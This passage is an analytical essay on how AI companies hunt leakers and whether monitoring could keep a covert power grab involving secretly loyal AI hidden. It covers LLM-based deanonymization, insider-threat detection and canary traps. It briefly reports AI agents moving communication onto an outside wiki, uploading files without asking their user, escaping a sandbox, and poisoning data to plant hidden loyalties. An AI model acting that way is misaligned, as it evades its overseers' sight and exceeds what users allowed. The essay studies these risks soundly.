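If twenty people know a secret, cutting each person's chance of disclosing it from 5% to 1% makes exposure unlikely instead of likely. Keeping the chance at 5% but telling only four people has almost the same effect. A leader can therefore protect the secret by frightening people or by telling fewer of them. Davidson and colleagues want many people to be involved, and the last row supports this, since a hundred frightened employees are about as likely to expose the secret as twenty less frightened ones.

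Nothing here shows that raising the expected cost from $200,000 to $1.2 million would cut anyone's chance of disclosing from 5% to 1%. The two calculations are separate, and connecting them would require research on how people respond to monitoring.

The formula also assumes that each person decides independently, which is doubtful. The leaders may have chosen all twenty for their loyalty, and all twenty may have watched the company dismiss a colleague. In the extreme case, either everyone discloses or nobody does, and the chance of exposure is 5% however many people know.

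In a milder, more believable case, the office is equally likely to be fearful, where nobody would speak, or relaxed, where each person would disclose with probability 10%. Each person's overall chance is still 5%, but the chance of at least one disclosure falls from 64% to 44%. Dependence can also raise the chance of exposure. If colleagues secretly agreed that one of them, chosen by lot, would go to a regulator, each would still have a 5% chance of disclosing, but exposure would be certain. Shared fear and careful selection seem more likely than a secret lottery, so 64% is probably too high for a group that a plotter has picked himself.

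### Deliberate and undirected silencing

One version of the argument is that leaders deliberately aim monitoring at their critics. Another is that ordinary security rules silence honest employees without anyone intending it, by keeping them from seeing wrongdoing or making them too frightened to report it.

To deliberately turn monitoring on whistleblowers, leaders must have a grave secret, expect someone to reveal it, and be able to direct a search without anyone in the security team, the legal department or the boardroom stopping them. Leaders have done grave wrong before, and *AI Integrity* (2026) cites Theranos, Volkswagen's emissions fraud and Enron as precedents for the danger of concentrated power without accountability. But a covert power grab using AI exists only in scenarios. OpenAI's dismissals over alleged leaks, which a later section covers, are evidence that AI companies look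 for leakers, but not that their leaders are hiding a plot.

The undirected version requires fewer assumptions. There must still be something seriously wrong, but nobody has to want the whistleblower to fail. The rules only have to treat her like any other leaker, and she has to know that they do.

Something close to this had already happened by 2024, through contracts more than monitoring. OpenAI had made departing employees choose between signing an aggressive non-disparagement agreement and risking the loss of shares they had already earned, according to Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*. Altman said that the provision embarrassed him and that the company had removed it from recent exit papers. Whatever its purpose, such a clause covers safety warnings as well as ordinary complaints. Several current OpenAI employees withheld their names when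 they endorsed the 2024 open letter on the right to warn, because they feared retaliation.

Rules that limit who sees what can have the same effect without frightening anybody. The shared code store that alarmed OpenAI's security-minded staff also meant that many people could have noticed something strange in one of its projects. Need-to-know rules make theft harder, but they also make disclosure less likely, because fewer people know each secret (say, four instead of twenty). They can hinder outsiders as well. *Secretly loyal AIs*, a post on LessWrong, lists reasons a secret loyalty might stay hidden, including access policies that keep evaluators from the information they need.

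Abolishing the rules would not be sensible. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, a rough research note on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts ordinary AI company employees among those who might corrupt training data to plant a secret loyalty in a model. Davidson and colleagues also want companies to log how staff use AI internally and review the logs for signs of tampering. A company with honest leaders could keep these controls and write exceptions for people who report to a regulator, since nobody there would have a reason to resist the exceptions. The problem is therefore easier to fix when leaders aren't aiming the monitoring at whistleblowers, and willingness to fix it would be a modest sign of good faith.

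Monitoring that discourages whistleblowers without anyone intending it could also lead to deliberate abuse. Davidson and colleagues suspect that many people who might seize power would try only if they found themselves in a position to succeed. A leader whose staff already know little and fear the security team is closer to that position, and he might never need to order a leak investigation.

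## The case that monitoring cannot keep a serious wrong hidden

On a more hopeful view, a leader with frightened staff and a watchful security team would still fail to keep a grave secret for long. Monitoring covers a company's computers, doors and printers, but not what people remember or what they tell each other on a walk. Some people will report a serious wrong even if they expect to be punished for it. And no company can stop employees from resigning, so anyone willing to leave can do so and then talk.

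The engineer who found the buried test result could have read the memo without printing it, resigned a month later and described it to a journalist. The log would show only that she had opened a file her job let her open, as several colleagues may also have done. Leaks continued at Meta after it fired people for leaking, so leak hunts don't seem to end them either.

The best examples come from AI companies, where staff have spoken out repeatedly since 2024.

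### Open letters and resignations

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI until 2024, refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement when he left, although that put nearly $2 million of shares he had already earned at risk. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that the law gave him little protection and that OpenAI backed down in the face of media coverage. He then spoke publicly about the company, and that August he told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that nearly half the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within months.

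Kokotajlo was also one of the thirteen signatories of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024. They asked companies to stop punishing criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent organization, and not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information after other routes have failed. In return they accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily. Six of the seven named signatories had already left the company they were criticizing. Of the five who still worked at an AI company, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name, and the four at OpenAI stayed anonymous. Those four, at least, seem to have been unable to speak openly without resigning.

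Two years later, many more people were willing to sign. On July 28, 2026, employees of several rival companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools to deliberately slow AI development. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, passes on a rough estimate that 10% of Anthropic's staff and 3% of OpenAI's had signed by that evening. Both companies endorsed the letter.

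A copy of the list made that day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 267 anonymous entries out of 1,134, nearly a quarter, even though having such senior colleagues on the list makes signing look safe. Some of the anonymous signers may simply have wanted to avoid attention online.

One named signatory was Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician who had trained models at OpenAI for three years before moving to Anthropic in May 2026. According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he raised his worries with his managers, considered a safety role, and talked to Kokotajlo, who told him quitting was the right decision. On September 8 he announced his resignation on X and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself. He wrote that the people building it "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade".

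Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He kept his OpenAI shares, though, so he risked less of what he already had than Kokotajlo did. In November he called those shares "blood money" and joked about liking money. After people mocked him, he promised to donate the shares' value to AI safety organizations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

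### What followed Coxon's resignation

The post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, also agreed publicly, and both still worked there.

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Their ideas ranged from a compulsory "kill switch" to a ban on superintelligence. Leaders of rival AI companies agreed it was time to slow down, according to *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* (Hindustan Times). On October 5, Coxon testified before the New York City Council, which was considering a bill to give whistleblowers a share of the penalties that AI companies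 pay.

The effect on policy was much smaller. Republican leaders in Congress gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent, and the House had only four working days left before the November election. One senior Democrat told Solender that people who bring him extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Anthropic went public in November in a record-setting debut and ended its first day of trading worth $1.3 trillion, while Coxon stood outside its headquarters with protesters.

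These events are good evidence that fear does not silence everyone at AI companies, but weaker evidence that secrets become public, because Coxon hadn't revealed one.

### Opinions, recollections and documents

Coxon rejects the label "whistleblower". According to the profile that Hindustan Times carried, he believes he revealed no company secrets and only said in public what AI researchers discuss in private. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later.

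He did leave the company remembering some things, which no access log could have prevented. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* recounts that he had heard colleagues at Anthropic call the next year or two "crunch time" for humanity. But that opinion was widely shared, and senior colleagues were willing to confirm it under their own names.

Sorting the disclosures by what an outsider could check makes the difference clearer.

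| Disclosure | What the public learned | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| *A Right to Warn* (2024) | Thirteen insiders thought companies were withholding information about risks | Mostly by trusting the signatories |
| Kokotajlo on departures (2024) | Nearly half of one group of safety staff had left | By asking the people who left |
| OpenAI's exit agreement (2024) | Its terms forbade former staff to criticize the company for life | By reading it |
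| *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) | Many staff and some leaders wanted a way to slow AI down | By counting the names |
| Coxon's resignation (2026) | Researchers feared in private what companies put more mildly in public | By asking other researchers |

Only the exit agreement was both hidden and backed by a document. It also shows that not everyone who resigns can speak, since it forbade people who had left OpenAI even to acknowledge that it existed. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who had seen the agreement, on the speculation that spread because nobody who had left was talking.

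Companies may tolerate opinions and still punish people who share information. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three researchers for mishandling "sensitive information". According to The Standard, all three had posted regularly about AI safety in the weeks before, and one had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reports that the information allegedly concerned AI agents that had gone out of control. If OpenAI's stated reason is the real one, its staff can say that AI might kill everyone but can lose their jobs for sharing details of an incident.

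### Whether a warning could expose a power grab

Coxon did not need proof, because hundreds of people shared his fear and few had a reason to deny it. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. But a chief executive accused of planting a secret loyalty in a model would deny it, and the people best placed to contradict him would be his accomplices.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a plot at a given company. Then a former employee accuses its leaders, without documents. If she thinks such an accusation is 20 times as likely when there is a plot as when there isn't, her estimate rises to about 2%. A second accuser with separate knowledge would raise it to 29%, and a third to 89%. A document that is 1,000 times as likely to exist if the plot is real would, on its own, raise her original estimate to 50%.

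The inputs are invented, but they show that several witnesses can make up for the lack of a document if they are independent. Three friends who have compared notes may count for little more than one. Even 2% is significant when the accusation is a coup, and could justify an inspection if the regulator had the power to carry one out. New York City Council's speaker got OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to send representatives to her hearing after her office warned that it could subpoena them, while SpaceX's AI unit failed to comply, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. Answering questions at a hearing is a much smaller concession than handing over training data.

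A warning could start the process of exposing a power grab, but only if it was specific enough for an inspector to know where to look. "The company is reckless" is too vague, but an employee could memorize "Ask for the data they added to the March training run" and repeat it outside the building.

She loses her access when she resigns. If the company then denies the data existed, she can't go back and copy the file, and the leaders may have time to delete it. She therefore has good reason to gather proof before she leaves, while the company can still monitor her.

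In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for cooperating on tasks. Moody (2026) writes that OpenAI seems to have known for many months without disclosing it. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) credits Reuters with revealing it in September. The secret came out, but the agents had left their messages on somebody else's website, and a plot that stayed on the company's own computers would leave no such trace.

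### If only five people know

The formula for the chance that at least one of *n* people discloses a secret also gives how likely each person must be to disclose it for the hopeful view to hold. For an even chance of exposure, each of 1,000 people needs only a 0.07% chance of disclosing. Each of twenty needs 3.4%, and each of five needs 13%, which is a lot to expect of people the plotter chose himself.

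The longer a plot lasts, the greater its leaders' risk of exposure. If each of the five has a 5% chance of disclosing it in any given year, independently of the others, the chance of exposure is 23% after one year and 54% after three.

If one of the five spoke up, the other four would also call her a liar. Monitoring could help the leaders keep the group at five, because an alert could show them that a sixth person had opened the wrong file.

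### If AI systems do the work

The argument that secrets come out relies on what staff see and remember, and staff may see less if AI does more of the research. *Pacing the Frontier* says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and Coxon has accused Anthropic of planning to let models build their successors as early as 2027.

If AI systems did most of that work, there would be fewer human witnesses, as Davidson and colleagues warned. Monitoring would also miss less, because private conversations and people's memories would become a smaller and smaller part of what happens inside the company. A human researcher can discuss an odd instruction with her husband over dinner. An AI system that receives the same instruction works on the company's computers, so the instruction, the work and any exchange with other AI systems can end up in records that the company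 controls. Its leaders could search, restrict or delete those records.

Automation could also shorten the plot. If it lasted three months instead of three years, the chance that one of the five discloses it would fall from 54% to about 6%.

Some witnesses would probably remain, such as whoever sets up the AI systems or pays for the computing. The German wiki also shows that AI agents don't always keep to their employer's systems. Still, the hopeful view is strongest for slow plots that need many people, and advanced AI could make plots faster and smaller.

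### Where the three views disagree

Part of the disagreement is about future AI, and nobody can settle that part now. The rest depends on four questions about how organizations already behave.

- Whom do leak hunts catch? Supporters of close monitoring expect mostly spies, thieves and careless staff. Critics who fear its repurposing expect a good number of honest people as well. On the hopeful view, investigators often find the source too late or not at all.
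- Does monitoring deter people from reporting wrongdoing? Kokotajlo and Coxon were not deterred, but people who were deterred don't write open letters.
- Do the law and disclosure channels protect people who report? If they do, an honest employee has little need to leak, and close monitoring costs the public less. If they don't, exposure depends on people who are willing to lose their jobs and perhaps a great deal of money.
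- Who controls the investigators? Strict controls could restrain a chief executive who cannot switch them off or direct them, but they would help one who can.

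## How an employer finds the source of a leak, and what AI adds

A leak investigation usually starts when a story is published and a manager wants to know who the source was. Employers rarely publish their procedures, but the steps depend largely on the records they hold. Suppose the journalist has published her story about the buried safety test, and one of the two executives has asked the head of security to find out who gave her the memo.

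The investigator first works out which document the story came from. He lists every fact in the article that the company had not made public and searches the company's files for each one. Small differences between documents help him. If a memo says the model failed 41 of 200 trials, while a slide deck that many more people saw says it failed "about a fifth", an article with the exact figure probably came from the memo. Mistakes can be even more useful, because a wrong date that appears in only one draft points to that draft.

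Next he lists the people who had permission to open the memo and the smaller number who opened it. The shorter list can include someone who never opened it and omit someone who knew what it said. An assistant may have opened the memo from an executive's account, and an employee who never opened it may have read it over a colleague's shoulder or heard about it in a meeting.

If other stories have appeared, the investigator compares the list of names for each story and looks for names that recur. He also looks for contact with outsiders in work email, calendars and the call records of company phones. This search will bring up lawyers, doctors and regulators as well as journalists, so he may learn that a colleague has made a lawful report while he is looking for somebody else.

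The investigator then examines devices. A company laptop may show which files its user copied, and when. Personal phones are harder to reach, though some employers ask to see them. OpenAI's security team asked to see three researchers' phones in 2026, according to Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Interviews often come last because they warn the source. They let an innocent person explain a strange record, but someone who panics and lies about a harmless contact may lose her job for the lie.

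By the end of the first step, the head of security has read the memo and knows roughly what the journalist knows. Before he looks for the source, he could ask a director whether the executives really hid the result, though nobody has told him to.

### Comparing several leaks

Comparing the lists of people who opened each leaked document looks like the most powerful step. Suppose a company has 3,000 staff, of whom 120 opened the document behind one story and 80 opened the document behind another. If opening one document made nobody more or less likely to open the other, the expected number of innocent people who opened both would be about 3,000 × (120/3,000) × (80/3,000), or 3. If 150 people opened the document behind a third story, the expected number who opened all three falls to about 0.2. If one person is on all three lists, that person looks guilty.

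But people open documents because of their jobs. Suppose all three documents concern a project with a team of 100 that includes the source, and its members are 90 of the 120 people who opened the first document, 60 of the 80 who opened the second and 90 of the 150 who opened the third. Even if the source's teammates choose independently which of the project's documents to open, the lists overlap far more.

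| Stories compared | Innocent people expected on every list, if access is independent | Innocent people expected on every list, if one team does most of the reading |
|---|---|---|
| One | 119 | 119 |
| Two | 3 | 53 |
| Three | 0.2 | 48 |

The third story has removed only about five innocent people from the list. An investigator who assumed the stories were independent evidence would think he had almost proved his case, but he would mostly have found out who works on the project. The innocent people still on the list are the source's close colleagues, who are also the most likely to have noticed the same wrongdoing.

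He could check for this by choosing three documents from the same project that nobody leaked and counting how many people opened all of them. If about fifty people did, then having opened all three leaked documents is weak evidence against anyone. If the leaked documents came from unrelated projects, an overlap would be much better evidence.

The comparison also works only if one person was behind every story. Eight people spoke to the Financial Times about OpenAI's shorter safety tests, and if different stories had different sources, those sources may not have opened the same files. Even with a single source and fully independent access, being the only name on the list doesn't prove that someone was the source. If there is only a 50% chance that the source opened all three documents herself, rather than hearing about one of them, there is about a one in seven chance that the only person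 on the list is innocent.

### Marked copies and metadata

A company can prepare for a leak by giving each recipient a slightly different copy of a document, a trick that Tom Clancy's novels popularized as the "canary trap". One copy might say that a test "began" on Monday, and another that it "started" then. Two possible wordings at each of seven places give 128 versions, enough for 120 recipients, and twelve places give 4,096, enough for a staff of 3,000. If a newspaper quotes a passage that contains three of the seven places, the investigator can narrow the 128 versions to 16.

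A marked copy is stronger evidence than an access log, but it shows which copy leaked and not who leaked it. The recipient may have forwarded it to a colleague or left it on a desk. Marking copies by hand is slow, and a careless change in wording can alter the meaning, so a company would have reason to save the method for its biggest secrets. A language model could write thousands of versions quickly, making it practical to mark even routine announcements.

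Files also carry *metadata*, information about the file itself, such as the account that created it and the time of the last edit. Photographs may include the time and the phone model, and some colour printers add faint dots that encode the printer's serial number. If a newspaper publishes an original file, the employer may be able to read all this. Metadata can also point to the wrong person, since a report written on an old template may still carry the name of the colleague who made the template.

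### OpenAI's leak-finding ChatGPT

In February 2026 the technology news site The Information reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had automated much of the matching and listing. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, when an article about the company's internal affairs appears, the security team gives the text to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. The system identifies files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them.

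ITC.ua's *OpenAI запустила кастомный ChatGPT, который следит за перепиской работников*, a Russian-language article relaying other outlets' reports, adds that the tool can reportedly recognize leaked information that a journalist has reworded. It also repeats, without evidence, a claim that the tool can shorten an investigation from weeks to minutes.

The Decoder notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows what makes this version of ChatGPT special. The only clue it offers is an internal AI agent, which OpenAI's engineers had recently described, that answers employees' questions using Slack messages and Google Docs and could also do this job. It is unclear whether the tool has caught anyone. OpenAI later dismissed the three researchers whose phones it had asked to see, but its statement in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* does not explain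 how the company came to suspect them. OpenAI also has not given a detailed public account of the tool's design or scale, so outsiders cannot tell who may run a search or whether the system skips messages to lawyers and regulators.

If the reports are accurate, the tool lists the people with access, and that list has the same weaknesses as one compiled by hand. The tool may also remove a safeguard. An investigator who matches facts to documents by hand has to read the memo about the safety test, but with the tool he can paste in the article and get a list of names without learning whether the story was true.

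### Reading every message

Investigators could search staff messages for keywords long before language models existed, but they could read only a small sample. Suppose 4,000 employees each write 50 messages a day, averaging 30 words, on 250 working days a year. That is 1.5 billion words a year. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 1,800 hours a year would get through 27 million, so the company would need about 56 full-time readers to read everything.

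*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of having OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol judge 1,000 documents, averaging about 750 words each, at $27. At that rate, reading 1.5 billion words a year would cost about $54,000, or $13.50 for each employee. The model was deciding whether a person or an AI had written each text, so a search for leaks might cost more or less. Still, $54,000 is probably less than one investigator's salary.

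A language model can also find internal messages that match an article's meaning but not its wording. If an article says that AI agents "broke out of their test environment" and the internal message says "sandbox escape", a keyword search for the article's words finds nothing, but a language model can connect the two. However, it will also find every other conversation about the same event. If staff discussed the escape in forty channels, the list of people who knew could run to hundreds.

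Some companies may have left staff messages unread without ever deciding to, simply because reading them cost too much. That expense protected honest whistleblowers as well as thieves, and the protection is disappearing.

### Recognizing an author

Writing style is little help in finding the source of a news story, because the journalist wrote it. It helps much more when the insider has written something herself, such as an anonymous complaint to a company hotline or a post on a forum.

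Desai and colleagues tested how well models can name the author of a single text without web access, a list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. One test used 15,136 anonymous peer reviews written for ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. To protect the reviewers, one researcher who had helped run the conference ran this test alone. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews.

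The model's confidence was a useful guide to whether it was right. On recently published texts, it was right 87% of the time when its confidence was at least 25%, and only 0.3% of all its answers were both wrong and given with at least 80% confidence. An employer could therefore act only on the confident answers.

Accuracy depended heavily on how familiar the writer was to the model. Claude Fable 5.2 identified 76% of the reviews by people it rated as very familiar and none of those by people it rated as unknown. An accountant who has never published anything would be fairly safe from this method, but many researchers at AI companies would not, because they publish papers and argue online. These researchers are also the staff most likely to understand a dangerous test result.

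An employer can use its own archive to make up for what an AI model doesn't know about its staff. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, had an AI agent list possible authors for each of 1,000 news articles. When the agent used only web search and the model's own knowledge, its list of 20 names included the true author 1.2% of the time. With a database of authors and samples of their work, it did so 78.1% of the time. With 100 names on each list, the rates were 21.1% without the database and 93.1% with it. These percentages may not carry over to staff complaints, which differ from news articles by professional writers. But most employers already have such a database in their years of email from every member of staff.

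If the investigator has already narrowed the suspects to a few people, a simpler method may be enough. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) describes training a separate copy of a small model on each of eight authors' works and checking which copy best predicted a new text. This method identified the right author every time. However, whole works give a model far more to learn from than a few emails do, and eight colleagues who write about the same project in the company's house style may be harder to tell apart.

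Models can also connect an employee to an account she runs under another name, mostly through what she writes about rather than how she writes. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. After the links and other direct identifiers were removed, an AI agent with web search identified 226 of the users and named the wrong person for 25, at $1 to $4 per user. Another test was closer to an employer's position, because it started from known LinkedIn profiles and looked for the matching forum accounts. With the system set so that 90% of its matches were correct, it found 68% of the accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000.

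Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts in public are probably easier to find than people who are trying to hide. Their results therefore apply more to forum users in general than to a careful whistleblower.

A match in style doesn't prove authorship either. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only a Reddit username and the name of a forum, and had it imitate the user. For 45% of the users it knew best, the same model then attributed at least one of its two imitations to the real person. An employee with a grudge could use a model this way to make an anonymous post look like a colleague's work.

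### Detecting insiders by their behaviour

Other tools look for insider threats even when there has been no leak. Companies already collect logs in products from Splunk, IBM, Microsoft and others, and vendors sell software that scans staff email and chat. Researchers are now testing whether language models can read such records and identify dangerous employees.

*LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026) describes a method that uses two models in turn. The method puts each employee's logins, emails, file use and web visits in chronological order and splits the record into overlapping stretches of ten events. The first model scores each stretch from 0 to 1 on 17 risk indicators, including after-hours work, heavy file use and activity that doesn't fit the person's job. The second model reads the scores in order and labels each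 stretch innocent or malicious.

Alghamdi and colleagues tested the system on a widely used set of simulated records from a company with 2,000 staff, 99 of them malicious. It beat the previous best system built on language models, which had caught every malicious stretch of activity but raised many false alarms. The test was easier than a real office would be, because all 9,571 stretches came from the 99 malicious employees and 46% were malicious. The other 1,901 employees, whom an employer would most want to avoid accusing, were left out. Alghamdi and colleagues acknowledge that their accuracy figures reflect this selected sample.

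*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested ten AI models on 51 days of simulated office life, where more than 96% of the records were harmless. The simulated staff included a careless employee, a disgruntled one, a thief and 48 innocent colleagues. Before anyone had misbehaved, eight of the models each flagged about one of the 48 innocent people, while Meta's Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39.

One innocent character, Chris, fared worse. The thief tricked him by phone and then logged in to his account. All ten models connected the call to the login, but eight still treated Chris as a suspect. The other two, including Claude Opus 4.6, cleared him because he had been working normally on his usual devices that day.

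### The false-alarm problem

Low error rates can still produce many false accusations, because few employees leak. Consider a company with 4,000 staff, five of them leakers, and a detector that catches 90% of leakers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag four or five leakers and about 40 other employees, so about nine in ten of the people it flags would be innocent.

The general rule is

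share of flagged people who are leakers = *p* × *c* / (*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*),

where *p* is the share of staff who leak, *c* the share of leakers whom the detector catches and *f* the share of innocent people it flags. Here *p* is 5/4,000 and the answer is about 10%. If 46% of the sample were guilty, as in the test by Alghamdi and colleagues, the same detector would be right 99% of the time it raised an alarm. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025), a study that made 1% of its simulated log entries threats, comes closer to real conditions, though even that may be generous.

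Flynt's better models wrongly flagged one innocent person in 48, which would be about 83 people at a company with 4,000 staff. If the detector with the 1% error rate ran there every month and its mistakes fell at random each time, it would flag about 450 innocent employees at least once in a year. In practice it would probably keep flagging the same people, such as a parent who works late or an auditor whose job is to read other departments' files.

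A second check helps if it uses different evidence. If another detector with the same error rates independently checked the 44 people, it would flag about four leakers and clear nearly all the innocent people. But a second tool that also treats late-night work as suspicious will repeat the first tool's mistakes, just as a third leak from the same project adds little to the comparison of access lists.

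An employer can also set the system to name someone only when its confidence in the match is very high. Lermen and colleagues estimated that one version of their matching system could keep 90% of its answers correct even if only one person in 10,000 had a match to find, but it would find only about 9% of the matches. Employers that want to avoid accusing innocent staff may therefore miss most leakers.

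The response to an alarm matters as much as the error rate. Forty mistakes may do little damage if the alarm only leads someone to look at a few records. But if investigators read forty people's messages, they will find things they were not looking for, possibly including a draft complaint to a regulator.

### Before anyone has reported

A detector that runs all the time can flag an employee who has disclosed nothing. Someone who is only looking into something odd may show several of the signs that Alghamdi and colleagues' system scores.

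Tasha, the disgruntled employee in Flynt's simulation, sends passive-aggressive Slack messages, logs in at odd hours and reads other departments' work tickets, but she never takes anything out of the company. Flynt's scoring counts her as a threat, so models get credit for flagging her, and all ten did. An engineer who had raised a safety problem three times without getting an answer might well behave in much the same way.

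The simulated thief, by contrast, kept his messages deliberately bland. Two of the ten models missed this change in tone, although all ten identified him from other evidence. Judging people by tone therefore risks exposing those who are openly angry and overlooking anyone who writes carefully. A later section covers the reported use of AI to monitor US federal workers, which raises a similar worry.

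Neither study tried to predict who would report wrongdoing. In Flynt's test, no model flagged any of the insiders before their behaviour changed, which suggests that these tools can detect what people do but cannot yet assess their character. Accurate prediction would be hard anyway, because so few employees ever report grave wrongdoing that most people on any list of likely whistleblowers would be flagged wrongly.

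But a leader with a secret to protect may not need accuracy. An honest company would be troubled by forty innocent names because it doesn't want to accuse or lose good staff. A leader planning a covert power grab could remove all 44 people's access to the project, call it a need-to-know rule and accuse nobody. The one who would have spoken up might never learn that anyone had flagged her. She would have no dismissal to contest and could no longer see the evidence.

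### AI agents in the conversation

Staff also increasingly ask AI agents questions, add them to group chats and have them summarize meetings. An employee who would once have asked a trusted colleague about the March test results may now ask an agent, which leaves a record of her question. In the case of the recorder in OpenAI's conference room, prosecutors have already relied on questions that the accused engineer allegedly put to an internal search tool.

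Agents also often have access to the account holder's identity. In an early test, Desai and colleagues saw Anthropic's coding assistant quote the account holder's email address while working out who had written one of that person's own texts. They then moved most of their tests to a setting without such information. A whistleblower who asks a workplace assistant to improve an anonymous complaint may leave the company a draft linked to her account.

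The same position could help expose wrongdoing. An agent that reads the leaders' messages would be well placed to send the coup warnings that Davidson and colleagues propose. But this depends on who sets the agent's instructions and who receives its alerts, and at most companies the leaders would decide both.

Agents may also leak things themselves. In 2026, according to CBS News, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had uploaded files to the internet to obtain a citation, without asking its user. If a journalist found such a file, an investigator might match it to an internal document and check the access log to see who had opened that document. The log could well lead to the employee whose account the agent was using, who may not have known the file had left the company.

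## Leak hunts at Apple, Tesla, Meta and Amazon

In the spring of 2018, somebody at Apple gave Bloomberg a long memo from the company's internal blog that warned staff against talking to the press. Apple wrote that it had caught 29 leakers in 2017 and that 12 of them were arrested. MacRumors' *Leaked Apple Memo Warns Employees About Leaking Info to Media* (2018) reprints the full memo, in which Apple describes its leak hunts in more detail than companies usually do.

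An Apple employee told a reporter about a meeting on the company's software plans. Hundreds of engineers had attended and thousands more people had received the details, but Apple still identified him. It didn't explain how. He told investigators that he hadn't expected to be caught. Someone else sent the press a link to the unreleased iOS 11 software, and Apple identified and fired that person within days. The company's forensic staff also caught several people who were giving product details to a blogger.

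All the examples in Apple's memo concern unreleased products or software. According to the memo, many leakers don't set out to leak, but reporters and bloggers befriend them online, flatter them and begin to pry. RAND's experts worried about foreign agents who do much the same. The memo doesn't mention employees who might approach a reporter because something was wrong.

The arrests are harder to interpret. CNN (2018) noted that Apple did not specify who had been arrested, and the memo's count included contractors and suppliers' staff as well as employees. MacDailyNews (2018) quotes Warren Braunig, a trade-secrets lawyer, who thought the arrests were unlikely to be for giving information to reporters. He said that leaking to reporters is usually a breach of contract, while stealing secrets for a competitor or hacking into Apple's systems is a crime. He called the mention of arrests an "over-the-top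 scare tactic". Apple wrote the memo to discourage leaks, so it had reason to let readers confuse press leaks with these crimes.

### A leaked meeting about pay

In September 2021 the press reported on a companywide Apple meeting at which managers had taken questions about pay equity and a Texas anti-abortion law. Chief executive Tim Cook told all staff by email that Apple was doing whatever it could to track down the leakers. According to Insurance Journal (2025), carrying Bloomberg's report, he added that "people who leak confidential information do not belong here". The information concerned working conditions, which US law lets employees discuss with one another.

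Apple dismissed two outspoken employees around that time. Ashley Gjøvik, a senior engineering program manager, had complained about possible chemical contamination at her office. Janneke Parrish, a program manager, helped lead #AppleToo, a campaign in which staff shared complaints about the company. Press reports in 2021 said that Apple had investigated Parrish over the leaked meeting and fired her for deleting files and apps from her work devices during the inquiry. She denied being the source of the leak.

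Both women went to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces workers' right to organize. In January 2023 MacRumors reported that the agency had concluded that Cook's email and Apple's rules about leaks broke the law. Gjøvik's case took almost three and a half years to settle. The NLRB's *Apple Inc* docket shows a charge over Apple's rules in October 2021, a formal complaint in autumn 2024 and a settlement in April 2025. Under the settlement Apple agreed to revise rules that had limited what staff could say about their working conditions, according to HR Grapevine's *Apple lawsuit prompts nationwide labor rights reset on confidentiality* (2025).

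Parrish's case was less successful. In January 2025 the agency's prosecutors issued a complaint that covered Cook's email, Apple's secrecy rules, her dismissal and the surveillance of staff. President Trump then replaced the general counsel, who decides which cases the agency pursues, and in September 2025 the new leadership withdrew all four claims. Apple has denied wrongdoing. No judge had ruled on whether the email was lawful, so the withdrawal left that question undecided. Parrish told Bloomberg that the withdrawal would have "a very clear chilling effect".

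### Messages on a work laptop

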